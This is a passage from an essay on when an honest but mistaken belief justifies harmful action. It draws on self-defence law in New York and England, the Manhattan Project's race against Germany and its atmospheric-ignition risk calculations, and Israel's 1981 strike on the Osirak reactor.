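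New York law allowed deadly force only if a person "reasonably believes" it to be necessary. Two lower courts held that this meant reasonable to the defendant, Goetz, and dismissed the most serious charges against him. In *People v Goetz* (1986), the state's highest court restored those charges. Legislators had based the statute on the Model Penal Code's rule on self-defence, which depends only on what the actor believes, but had added the word "reasonably". The word would add almost nothing if a belief had only to seem reasonable to the person holding it. The court also warned that this reading would let people set their own standards for when they may shoot, however strange their thinking.

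The standard still takes account of the defendant's situation. A jury may consider the size and behaviour of the people he faced, what he knew about them and what had happened to him before. Goetz's earlier mugging was relevant, but the jury had to decide whether a reasonable person with that history would have believed he had to shoot.

In 1987 the jury acquitted Goetz of attempted murder and assault and convicted him only of illegally possessing a gun. Nine years later a civil jury ordered him to pay Cabey $43 million. Requiring a reasonable belief does not guarantee a strict jury, but it does prevent the defendant from setting the standard.

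### Honest mistakes in English law

In *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General*, the Supreme Court judges Lloyd-Jones and Stephens (2023) trace how English criminal law treats a defendant who mistakenly believes that force is needed. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1984), the defendant had punched a man he thought was assaulting a youth. The man had in fact seen the youth rob a woman and was trying to hold him. The Court of Appeal held that a jury must judge the defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, even if his mistake was unreasonable. The Privy Council approved this approach in *Beckford v The Queen* (1988), an appeal from Jamaica against a murder conviction, and Parliament put it into section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008.

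Assault requires an intent to use unlawful force, and a person who believes he is fending off an attack intends only to use lawful force. In *Beckford*, Lord Griffiths therefore concluded that a person who genuinely believes he is under attack has a defence, even without reasonable grounds for the belief.

The rule has limits. A jury may take the unreasonableness of a belief as evidence that the defendant never held it. The force must also be reasonable, by the jury's own standard, for the attack he thought he faced, so a man who honestly thinks someone is about to slap him may not shoot.

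Defendants also cannot rely on a mistake caused by drink or drugs they took voluntarily. The law makes no similar exception for people who have talked themselves into a belief. Clifford's shipowner was sober and took several days to convince himself that his ship was safe, and under a rule of this kind his belief would count as honest.

English civil law is stricter. In 1998 a police officer searching a flat in Sussex shot James Ashley dead in his bedroom. CASCAIDr's *Ashley & Another v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2017), a case summary by a legal advice charity, describes how the officer entered the dark room with his finger on the trigger and fired within seconds. Ashley was naked and unarmed. A criminal court acquitted the officer, and Ashley's family sued the police for battery.

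When the case reached the House of Lords in 2008, Lord Scott set out three possible rules for a defender who makes a mistake. They correspond roughly to judging an act by the actor's beliefs, the evidence and the facts. The table assumes that the force was proportionate to the attack the defender feared.

| The defender's situation | Honest belief is enough | A mistake must be reasonable | The danger must be real |
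|---|---|---|---|
| A real attack is coming | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |
| There is no attack, but the mistake is reasonable | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds | Defence fails |
| There is no attack, and the mistake is honest but unreasonable | Defence succeeds | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| The defender only pretends to fear an attack | Defence fails | Defence fails | Defence fails |

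English criminal courts accept a plea of self-defence based on an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one, but the House of Lords decided that in civil cases the mistake must also be reasonable. Lord Scott explained that a criminal court decides whether to punish someone, and people should not generally be punished for honest mistakes. A civil court has to decide between the rights of two people, and if it accepted an unreasonable mistake as a defence, one person's poor judgment would take away another's right not to be attacked.

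The police had already agreed to compensate the Ashleys for all their losses, but the House of Lords still let the battery claim go ahead. Palmer and Steele point out in *Police Shootings and the Role of Tort* that two judges in the majority clearly accepted that a civil claim can vindicate the victim's rights even when no money is in dispute. A court can find that the shooting wronged Ashley without finding that the officer committed a crime.

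### The police rule and its reversal

Police discipline falls between punishment and compensation, and the test for self-defence in English disciplinary cases has recently changed. In December 2015 armed police surrounded a car near a London court. They had intelligence that the men inside had guns and planned to free two prisoners on their way to be sentenced. An officer known as W80 opened the front passenger door and shot Jermaine Baker dead. W80 said that Baker had ignored orders to put his hands on the dashboard and had moved them quickly towards a bag on his chest. There was no gun in the bag, but there was an imitation machine gun in the back of the car.

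Prosecutors decided there was too little evidence to charge W80. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, accepted that he had honestly believed Baker was reaching for a gun, but ordered a disciplinary hearing on whether the mistake was reasonable. Recordings showed some officers had told Baker to put his hands up, and the wound to his wrist suggested that his hand was raised to about neck level with the palm facing the windscreen. W80 had fired almost immediately after opening the door.

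W80 challenged the order, and in 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Lloyd-Jones and Stephens noted that older regulations had barred officers from "knowingly" using more force than was reasonable, and that the government had dropped the word in 2008. They also reasoned that police discipline is partly meant to help officers and forces learn from mistakes. If an honest belief were enough, a hearing could not consider whether an officer should have avoided a fatal mistake. The judges expressed no view on whether W80's mistake was reasonable.

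The rule lasted three years. In October 2025, *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor*, a government-commissioned review, advised going back to honest belief. Godwin, a former police chief, and Fulford, a former judge, thought that the judgment had damaged morale and recruitment, and that forces could learn from shootings without it. For example, the College of Policing revised its guidance on armed policing even though a public inquiry into Baker's death had found that W80 acted lawfully under the criminal test.

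Godwin and Fulford's evidence on recruitment is suggestive but not strong. Police chiefs reported a loss of 583 armed officers, or 8.8%, since April 2019. That decline began four years before the Supreme Court's judgment, and Godwin and Fulford accept that the judgment was only one of several causes, though they think it was probably a significant one.

In January 2026 Baroness O'Loan tried to write the Supreme Court's rule into the regulations, in an amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The government instead adopted an opposing standard, which has applied since 30 June 2026. Under it, officers should use force only when they "honestly believe this to be necessary", and the force itself should be necessary, proportionate and reasonable. *Police misconduct and use of force*, a note on the change by the law firm Weightmans, explains that panels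 still decide the facts on the balance of probabilities and are unlikely to accept that an officer honestly held a highly implausible belief.

The old test still formally applies to allegations that came to light before that date. But the IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) advises dropping such cases, except in unusual circumstances, if the officer would have no case to answer under the new test. The IOPC had argued for keeping the old test, but it now thought it unfair to dismiss officers for conduct that would no longer count as misconduct. In August the IOPC withdrew proceedings against Sergeant Martyn Blake, who shot Chris Kaba dead in 2022 and was acquitted of murder. Morning Star's *Chris Kaba's family hits out at misconduct rule change* had reported in July that the family criticised the policy.

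### Who should bear an honest mistake

The case for accepting honest belief as a defence is strongest when the defendant faces prison. People who make an unreasonable mistake don't know they are making one, and they may have done what would have been right if the danger had been real, so it seems harsh to treat them as murderers. Police officers also have a special claim to sympathy, because they face these situations on other people's behalf, and armed officers in Britain volunteer for the work.

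The reasonable-mistake test already allows for the ministers' other concern, that officers make split-second decisions and should not be judged in hindsight. The standard is what a reasonable officer would have believed with the same information and in the same few seconds. Lloyd-Jones and Stephens said that an officer who relies on false intelligence is not acting unreasonably unless he has reason to doubt it. So the two tests differ only over mistakes that a reasonable officer in the same position would have avoided. Under the 2026 rule, an officer who makes such a mistake cannot be disciplined for it if his belief was honest and the force was proportionate to the danger he imagined.

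But a person who raises his hands because one officer has told him to cannot protect himself from another who thinks he is reaching for a gun and shoots him. Someone has to bear the risk of an unreasonable mistake, and the officer can do more to reduce it by training and taking care. An officer who makes such mistakes is not necessarily wicked, but it may still be unwise to give him a gun. The Supreme Court's rule therefore seems better for deciding whether an officer keeps the job, while the honest-belief rule is easier to defend for deciding whether he is guilty of murder.

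The argument for honest belief is an argument against punishing people, and it does not justify permission in advance. People who claim necessity are asking for permission, and they often have months or years to check their beliefs. The allowances the law makes for a frightened officer in a dark bedroom do not carry over to a plan that a committee has discussed all year.

### Paying for a justified act

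Someone who chose correctly may still have to pay for the damage. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm came up. No tug would come to take the ship out, so the crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind and waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 in damage.

In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had acted prudently by keeping the ship tied to the dock during the storm. It still made the shipping company pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Justice Lewis dissented, arguing that people who run docks accept the risk of storms when they do business with ships. His argument is fair for dock owners, who can charge for the risk, but it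 would not apply to a stranger whose property happened to be nearby.

The duty to pay also improves the actor's judgment. Suppose that casting off would have meant a 50% chance of losing a $20,000 ship, an expected loss of $10,000. A company that had to pay for damage to the dock would still have stayed, because the damage was only $500. If staying had been certain to wreck a $15,000 dock, the same company would have cast off, but a company that did not have to pay would have stayed and left the dock owner with the larger loss.

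In *Ashley*, Lord Scott was drawn to a similar idea, and thought there was a good deal to be said for allowing the defence in civil cases only if the danger was real. He could not easily see why even a reasonable mistake should cancel the victim's right. Under that rule, anyone who had carelessly given the defender false information might have to share the cost. He left the question open because nobody had argued for the rule. New Law Journal's *Trespass to the person* (2008) likewise reported that a reasonable belief might not always be enough.

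Compensation works only if the victim survives to receive it and whoever caused the harm can afford it. Goetz declared bankruptcy after the verdict in Cabey's favour. Someone whose plan could kill thousands of people cannot promise them the compensation that the dock owner received.

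## Building the atomic bomb before Germany could

During the Second World War, American and British scientists built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In 1939 they had good reason for this fear. By the end of 1944 they had good evidence that Germany had no bomb and would not get one in time, but almost all of them kept working on the bomb.

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had written, asking President Franklin Roosevelt to support work on an atomic bomb. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) recounts that Einstein's letters drew attention to Carl von Weizsäcker, a physicist with close ties to the German government who would know that such a weapon was possible. In Britain, two refugees,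 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum arguing that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best reply was to threaten Germany with the same weapon.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) defends the decision to race Germany to the bomb. The German war office started a secret fission project in 1939, and Germany could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the whole atomic project. Germany's main weakness was that the Nazis had driven out so many of its best physicists. Ord accepts that racing probably made a German bomb slightly more likely, because signs of American work encouraged the Germans somewhat. But racing reduced the chance of the worst outcome, in which Hitler alone had the bomb.

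### What the Allies knew about the German project

For years the Americans had almost no direct evidence about German work on a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. The assumption was a sensible precaution, but it was also an argument for giving his own project more money. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort to affect the war, and assumed that the Americans would not manage it either.

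By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not a serious threat. General Leslie Groves, head of the American Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while some reports still suggested otherwise. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was speaking to them of the race in the past tense.

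The best evidence came from Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for German atomic research. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, studied documents from Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves wanted more proof, and got it in the spring of 1945 when the Allies captured the German laboratories and scientists.

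Groves had a point, because even a small chance of a German bomb was worth guarding against. But he was asking for proof that no hidden project existed, which nobody could supply until Germany had lost the war. The Americans' own work also gave them reason to doubt that there was one. At its peak, their project employed about one in every thousand Americans, and it was hard to see how Germany could be hiding anything similar under heavy bombing.

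### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was working in Liverpool when Germany invaded his country. He had doubts about working on a bomb, but persuaded himself that it was "the only way to stop the Germans from using it against us" (quoted in Miller, 2005, *leaving manhatten project*). He hoped the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler, and never meant the Allies to use the weapon. He later saw that deterrence might fail, because Hitler might well have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker, whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

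Rotblat joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, early in 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, describes a dinner that March at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day. In an interview in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to the bomb. Towards the end of the year he learned that they had given up on building one, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a page from the US Department of Energy's information office, he was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

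His reason for joining contained a stop condition, a fact that would end the actor's reason for going ahead. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason. Rotblat asked some of them, then and later, why they did not leave, and recorded these answers:

- The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about its use should wait until after the test.
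- Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to deal with the future of the weapon once there was peace.
- Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would harm their careers.

He thought even these people were a minority, and most scientists at the laboratory were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's account, forty years later, of other people's motives, and he had an obvious interest in contrasting them with his own. Still, only the answer about Japan is a claim that the bomb was necessary.

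Rotblat could not put his argument to his colleagues when it might have mattered. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that the accusation was false, but they still insisted that he keep quiet. According to a 2005 letter in The New York Review of Books, based on e-mails with Rotblat, they threatened to arrest him if he told anyone why he was going. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and this was probably true. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he learned in March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her.

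Einstein, who never worked on the bomb, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." He was judging his 1939 letter by facts that nobody had at the time, and sending it was reasonable on the evidence he had. He may also have exaggerated its effect. Ord describes how a badly run committee held up the American work for most of the next three years, until British results persuaded the US government to spend heavily on it.

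### New reasons for the same bomb

By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project had other purposes. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), a technical history from Los Alamos, describes the project's ultimate goal as a weapon powerful enough to end the war and perhaps limit future escalation. That goal was a reason to finish the bomb whether or not Germany had one.

It was also a good reason, or at least a serious one. Many estimates of the deaths on both sides in an invasion of Japan were far higher than the roughly 220,000 people the two bombs had killed by the end of the year. Without the atomic bombs, conventional raids would still have killed people in Japanese cities. A single raid on Tokyo in March had killed about 100,000. Civilians in Japanese-occupied Asia were also dying for as long as the war lasted. Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing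 of Nagasaki. Some scientists also hoped that seeing what the weapon did would frighten governments out of fighting another great war.

Ord accepts that avoiding an invasion was a sensible aim, but argues that an invasion would have been necessary only because the Allies demanded unconditional surrender. Roosevelt had made that demand on impulse while speaking to reporters in 1943, and nobody wanted to withdraw it. The Soviet Union also declared war on Japan between the two bombings, so it is hard to know how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

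The debate over using the bomb on Japan involved a different third option. With Germany, the danger of waiting was that Hitler would get the bomb first. Japan was nowhere near having one, so the Americans could consider warning it, demonstrating the weapon or offering better terms, although people were dying every week the war went on. In June 1945 a scientific panel looked for a convincing demonstration and reluctantly reported that it could not find one. On 17 July Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman.

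Szilard had helped start the project and had not changed his mind about Germany, but the project's purpose had changed, and he thought the new purpose needed its own justification. Byrnes had given him a much worse reason for continuing, which by Szilard's account was that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. When good and bad reasons all favour continuing, people may never have to work out which one they are acting on.

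### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The group's leader, Robert Oppenheimer, was alarmed enough to travel to see Compton. Hans Bethe, who was also at the Berkeley meeting, told Horgan the story in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and said he had convinced Teller, and then Oppenheimer after Oppenheimer returned.

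Philip Ball explains in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that Compton and Oppenheimer continued the project while they worked out the risk, because they thought the danger of a German bomb left them no choice.

The fullest surviving calculation is in LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos. They compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes. Fusion can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

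Where the three physicists were uncertain, they exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react at every collision. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose more energy than fusion produced at every temperature. The margin was smallest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the Nagasaki bomb was a little over three metres long. With a bomb that large, the radiation would carry off still more energy by colliding with electrons, and the reaction would stop.

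Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their main finding, that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started". They were less confident at the end, where they mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way and wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

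Häggström writes that the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 despite this inconclusive ending, but the report is dated August 1946, thirteen months later. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished one in 1943, and the decision has to be judged on what the physicists knew by the time of the test. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain, but Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a later hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Bethe's public wording also became firmer. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and in the 1970s he called it impossible. He was right about the physics. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that even igniting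 the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as seawater contains.

### The "three in a million" figure

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to her, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. If he did set this limit, it was a rare example of a numerical stop condition. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

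The story is too doubtful to use as evidence of what the scientists thought the risk was. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, because the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible and had not produced a probability. Nautilus adds that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. The number has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

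Compton is also supposed to have said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending human life. If so, he understood that beating Germany could not justify every risk. But the handful of physicists who judged whether this risk was small enough were also building the bomb. Ord argues that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review and that the scientists were open to motivated reasoning, or weighing evidence to reach a conclusion that suited them. He suggests that a second team could have repeated the analysis independently, and a third could have argued against continuing. Both could have worked in secret.

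Few people outside the project could have objected. Roosevelt had restricted atomic policy to a small committee, and scientists had orders not to discuss it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in *Principles for the AGI Race* that Congress was mostly not told about the project. Truman learned the details only when he became president in April 1945. The former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders that they had considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hitler did hear about a similar fear. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the planet might burn under his rule.

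### The people downwind of Trinity

The test did not ignite the atmosphere, but it exposed people to radioactive fallout, which the project's doctors had expected. Ranching families lived within about twenty miles of the site, and many people in the region drank rainwater from their roofs and milk from their own animals. The army had soldiers and trucks ready for an evacuation but never ordered one. It warned nobody nearby, and afterwards announced that an ammunition store had exploded.

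Five days later the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the dust had been a serious hazard over a wide area. He advised holding any similar test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers, though they stressed how uncertain the doses were.

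Secrecy may explain why the army did not tell these families about the bomb, but the army could still have moved the nearest ones away for a few days by using its story about ammunition before the test. Preventing a German bomb could not have been the reason for leaving them there, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered $50,000 to people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of the later tests in Nevada. It left out the people downwind of Trinity, who campaigned for years to be included, and it expired in June 2024 without covering them. Congress revived the law and extended it to them in the budget act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, almost eighty years after the test. People who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed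 a listed cancer can now claim $100,000, and relatives can claim for those who have died. The families near Trinity had at least as good a claim to compensation as the dock owner in Minnesota, but most of those who were adults at the time of the test died before the government accepted it.

### Theodore Hall's opposite conclusion

While security officers were investigating Rotblat, two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, really were passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Hall, an American who had arrived at the laboratory at eighteen, contacted Soviet agents while on leave in New York in October 1944 and began giving them information about the plutonium bomb.

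Hall later explained that he had feared an American monopoly. He thought that if only one country had the bomb after the war, it might become aggressive, particularly if an economic depression brought extremists to power. Supporters of the project thought the world would be safer if the United States had the bomb first, while Hall thought it would be safer if the United States did not have it alone. Both beliefs seem to have been sincere, but they led to opposite acts, and anyone who accepts sincerity as a justification has to accept both acts.

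The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried a third option. He shared the fear of an arms race and wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, as part of an agreement on control. In 1944 he took the idea to Roosevelt, who was interested, and then to Winston Churchill, who rejected it. Ord thinks the Allies would have lost little by trying, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. Bohr's plan might have failed anyway, but he put it to people who could refuse it, whereas Hall, at nineteen, made the decision himself for everyone who would live with the result.

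The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. American officials had expected it in 1953 at the earliest, according to Houghton, although they had judged the German project correctly in 1944. Hall's defenders argue that the Soviet bomb restrained the United States during the Cold War. His critics reply that it gave Stalin the confidence to back the invasion of South Korea in 1950. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that the Americans were reading Soviet messages. In a 1997 statement, he admitted that he had been wrong about the Soviet state and could easily have been wrong about what was necessary, but he still thought he had been right on the main point.

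## Striking first to stop a rival

A government that fears a rival's bomb can build its own, as the Allies did, or it can destroy the rival's project. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start up. The attack wrecked the reactor in less than two minutes and killed a French engineer and, by most accounts, ten Iraqi soldiers.

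Israel gave its reasons the next day, in the Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It said reliable sources had told it that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make atomic bombs, and that the reactor would start up in early July or early September. Bombing it after that, Israel argued, would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harm tens of thousands of people. No Israeli government could do that, so if Israel waited, it would have to watch while Iraq made its bombs. The air force had struck on a Sunday because it expected the foreign experts to be away, and the government announced, wrongly, that none of them had been hurt.

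Israel was claiming that this was its last chance to strike, and it took the people of Baghdad into account. But it treated the start-up date as the deadline for stopping an Iraqi bomb, when it was only the deadline for bombing the reactor without causing fallout. A running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which engineers must then extract and build into a weapon. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2005) collected estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The last column of the table shows how long it would have taken to make 5 kg, enough for one bomb of the most sophisticated design.

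| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

All these figures hold only if Iraq evaded inspection. The CIA thought a modified reactor might make 10 kg of plutonium a year, but that Iraq could hardly modify it without anyone noticing. Even by Israel's estimate, Iraq would have needed more than seven months after start-up to make the plutonium for a bomb, and more time to build it.

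Israel had already tried to stop the project by asking France to end its help, and its agents had blown up reactor parts in a French factory in 1979. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq’s Osirak 1981*, the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, warned Washington in June 1980 that Israel would feel compelled to act alone unless French policy changed. French policy was changing, partly in secret. *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021) describes documents that reveal French plans to keep Iraq from getting a bomb. France had also developed a reactor fuel that could not be used in a weapon, and in May 1981 it had elected a president, François Mitterrand, who was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports. Israel could not rely on plans it had not been told about, but it could have found out what Mitterrand would do before it attacked.

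### The Caroline standard

The United Nations Charter bans states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before the attack comes. Those who believe it can do so lawfully usually cite a dispute from 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was bringing them supplies. A British force crossed to the American shore at night, set the ship on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died.

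In 1841 the American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate. It is not clear that the British raid met this standard. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the affair, quotes an English lawyer who in 1842 thought the raid was plainly self-defence, because the rebels were firing on the British frontier day and night. It also quotes a modern historian who thought the raid hardly met Webster's requirements.

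Israel's strike on Osirak was much further from the standard. The reactor was not being used to attack Israel, and the government had time to deliberate, since it could choose which day of the week to strike. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israel's military intelligence, explains the difficulty in *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS. A state can easily destroy a reactor early on, when few others will accept its right to do so, but by the time they would accept it, the reactor is running and the state can no longer attack.

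This is a reasonable objection to Webster's wording, and it resembles the case for releasing water from a dam before it is about to burst. Some lawyers have tried to allow for it. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that a state judging whether an attack by an armed group is imminent may consider whether it will have another opportunity to act, along with how near and how probable the attack is. A closing opportunity alone would justify far too many first strikes, since almost any danger is easiest to remove while it is still small and uncertain.

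On 19 June, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981) condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. All fifteen Council members, including the United States, voted for it. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons, and that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory. It asked Israel, which had not joined the treaty, to open its nuclear sites to inspection. It also said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

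In the published United Nations debate, the French delegate asked where the world would end up if a state could declare itself the judge of another's intentions. France was not neutral, since it had sold Iraq the reactor and lost a citizen in the raid, but the objection's validity does not depend on who makes it. Spain's delegate objected to a state acting as "judge, party and policeman", which is nearly the same complaint Lord Coleridge had made about Dudley. The Spanish delegate added that other countries could follow Israel's example and attack Israel's own nuclear sites. Ten years later Iraq fired missiles at the Israeli reactor at Dimona and called it revenge for Osirak.

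### What Iraq was doing before and after the raid

American forces captured millions of Iraqi state records after the 2003 invasion, and some of the scientists began to talk about their work. This evidence supports Israel's fear of Saddam Hussein better than it supports Israel's claim about the reactor.

Saddam said at a private meeting in March 1979 that an Iraqi bomb would deter Israel from using its own, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011). He said Iraq and its allies could then fight a long conventional war to take back the land they had lost in 1967. Brands and Palkki conclude in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that he wanted the weapon mainly for attack. He never worked out how such a war would go, but he had not planned carefully before invading Iran in 1980 either.

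In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources and found that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid and that the raid triggered one. A passage quoted by USC Dornsife describes the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". In a Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she explains that Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak. It wanted the reactor to build the skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable, uninspected one. The reactor was less innocent than France claimed, but Iraq was much further from a bomb than Israel had said.

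After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been under arrest since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that Iraq could learn to deceive the inspectors. The inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Jafar's staff worked on enriching uranium at sites they didn't know about.

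That secrecy was a serious setback for Israel. French technicians had been at Osirak continuously, and taking enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up extra fuel, which Iraq could get only from France. Inspection would probably have given Israel some warning, even though Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. The programme that followed gave almost no warning, and Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when war interrupted the work in 1991.

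Some of this evidence may be unreliable. Scientists who say they began work on a bomb only because Israel attacked them have a motive to tell it that way. Reiter cites an order from Saddam in December 1979 to build a weapon, which would mean the decision came before the raid. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a professional liar. An American investigation in 2004, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), also concluded that the raid and the failure to replace the reactor had pushed Iraq into more secretive enrichment work.

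### The case that the raid bought time

Defenders of the raid point out that Saddam had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, or when an American-led coalition drove him out the next year. If he had had one, the coalition might not have dared to fight. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder route to a bomb. Yadlin argues that the delay lasted much longer than anyone could have predicted from the technical damage, because wars and other troubles kept Iraq from recovering.

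Reiter answers Jeremy Tamsett, whose case for this view he considers the best. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own figure. Iraqi scientists had also not solved several weapon design problems by 1991, which would have delayed them whether they used plutonium or uranium. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to the war and inspections that ended the programme. By one estimate, without the war and inspections, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

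To know whether the raid helped, we would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if Israel had not bombed Osirak. France might have cut off the fuel at the first sign of cheating, or ignored the cheating to protect its contracts. Saddam might have been content with a slow programme, or started a secret one as soon as inspectors got in his way. More documents could show what these governments planned, but not what France would have done, because it never had to decide whether to cut off the fuel. Politicians on both sides have sounded very certain, which may be more surprising than the continuing disagreement among experts.

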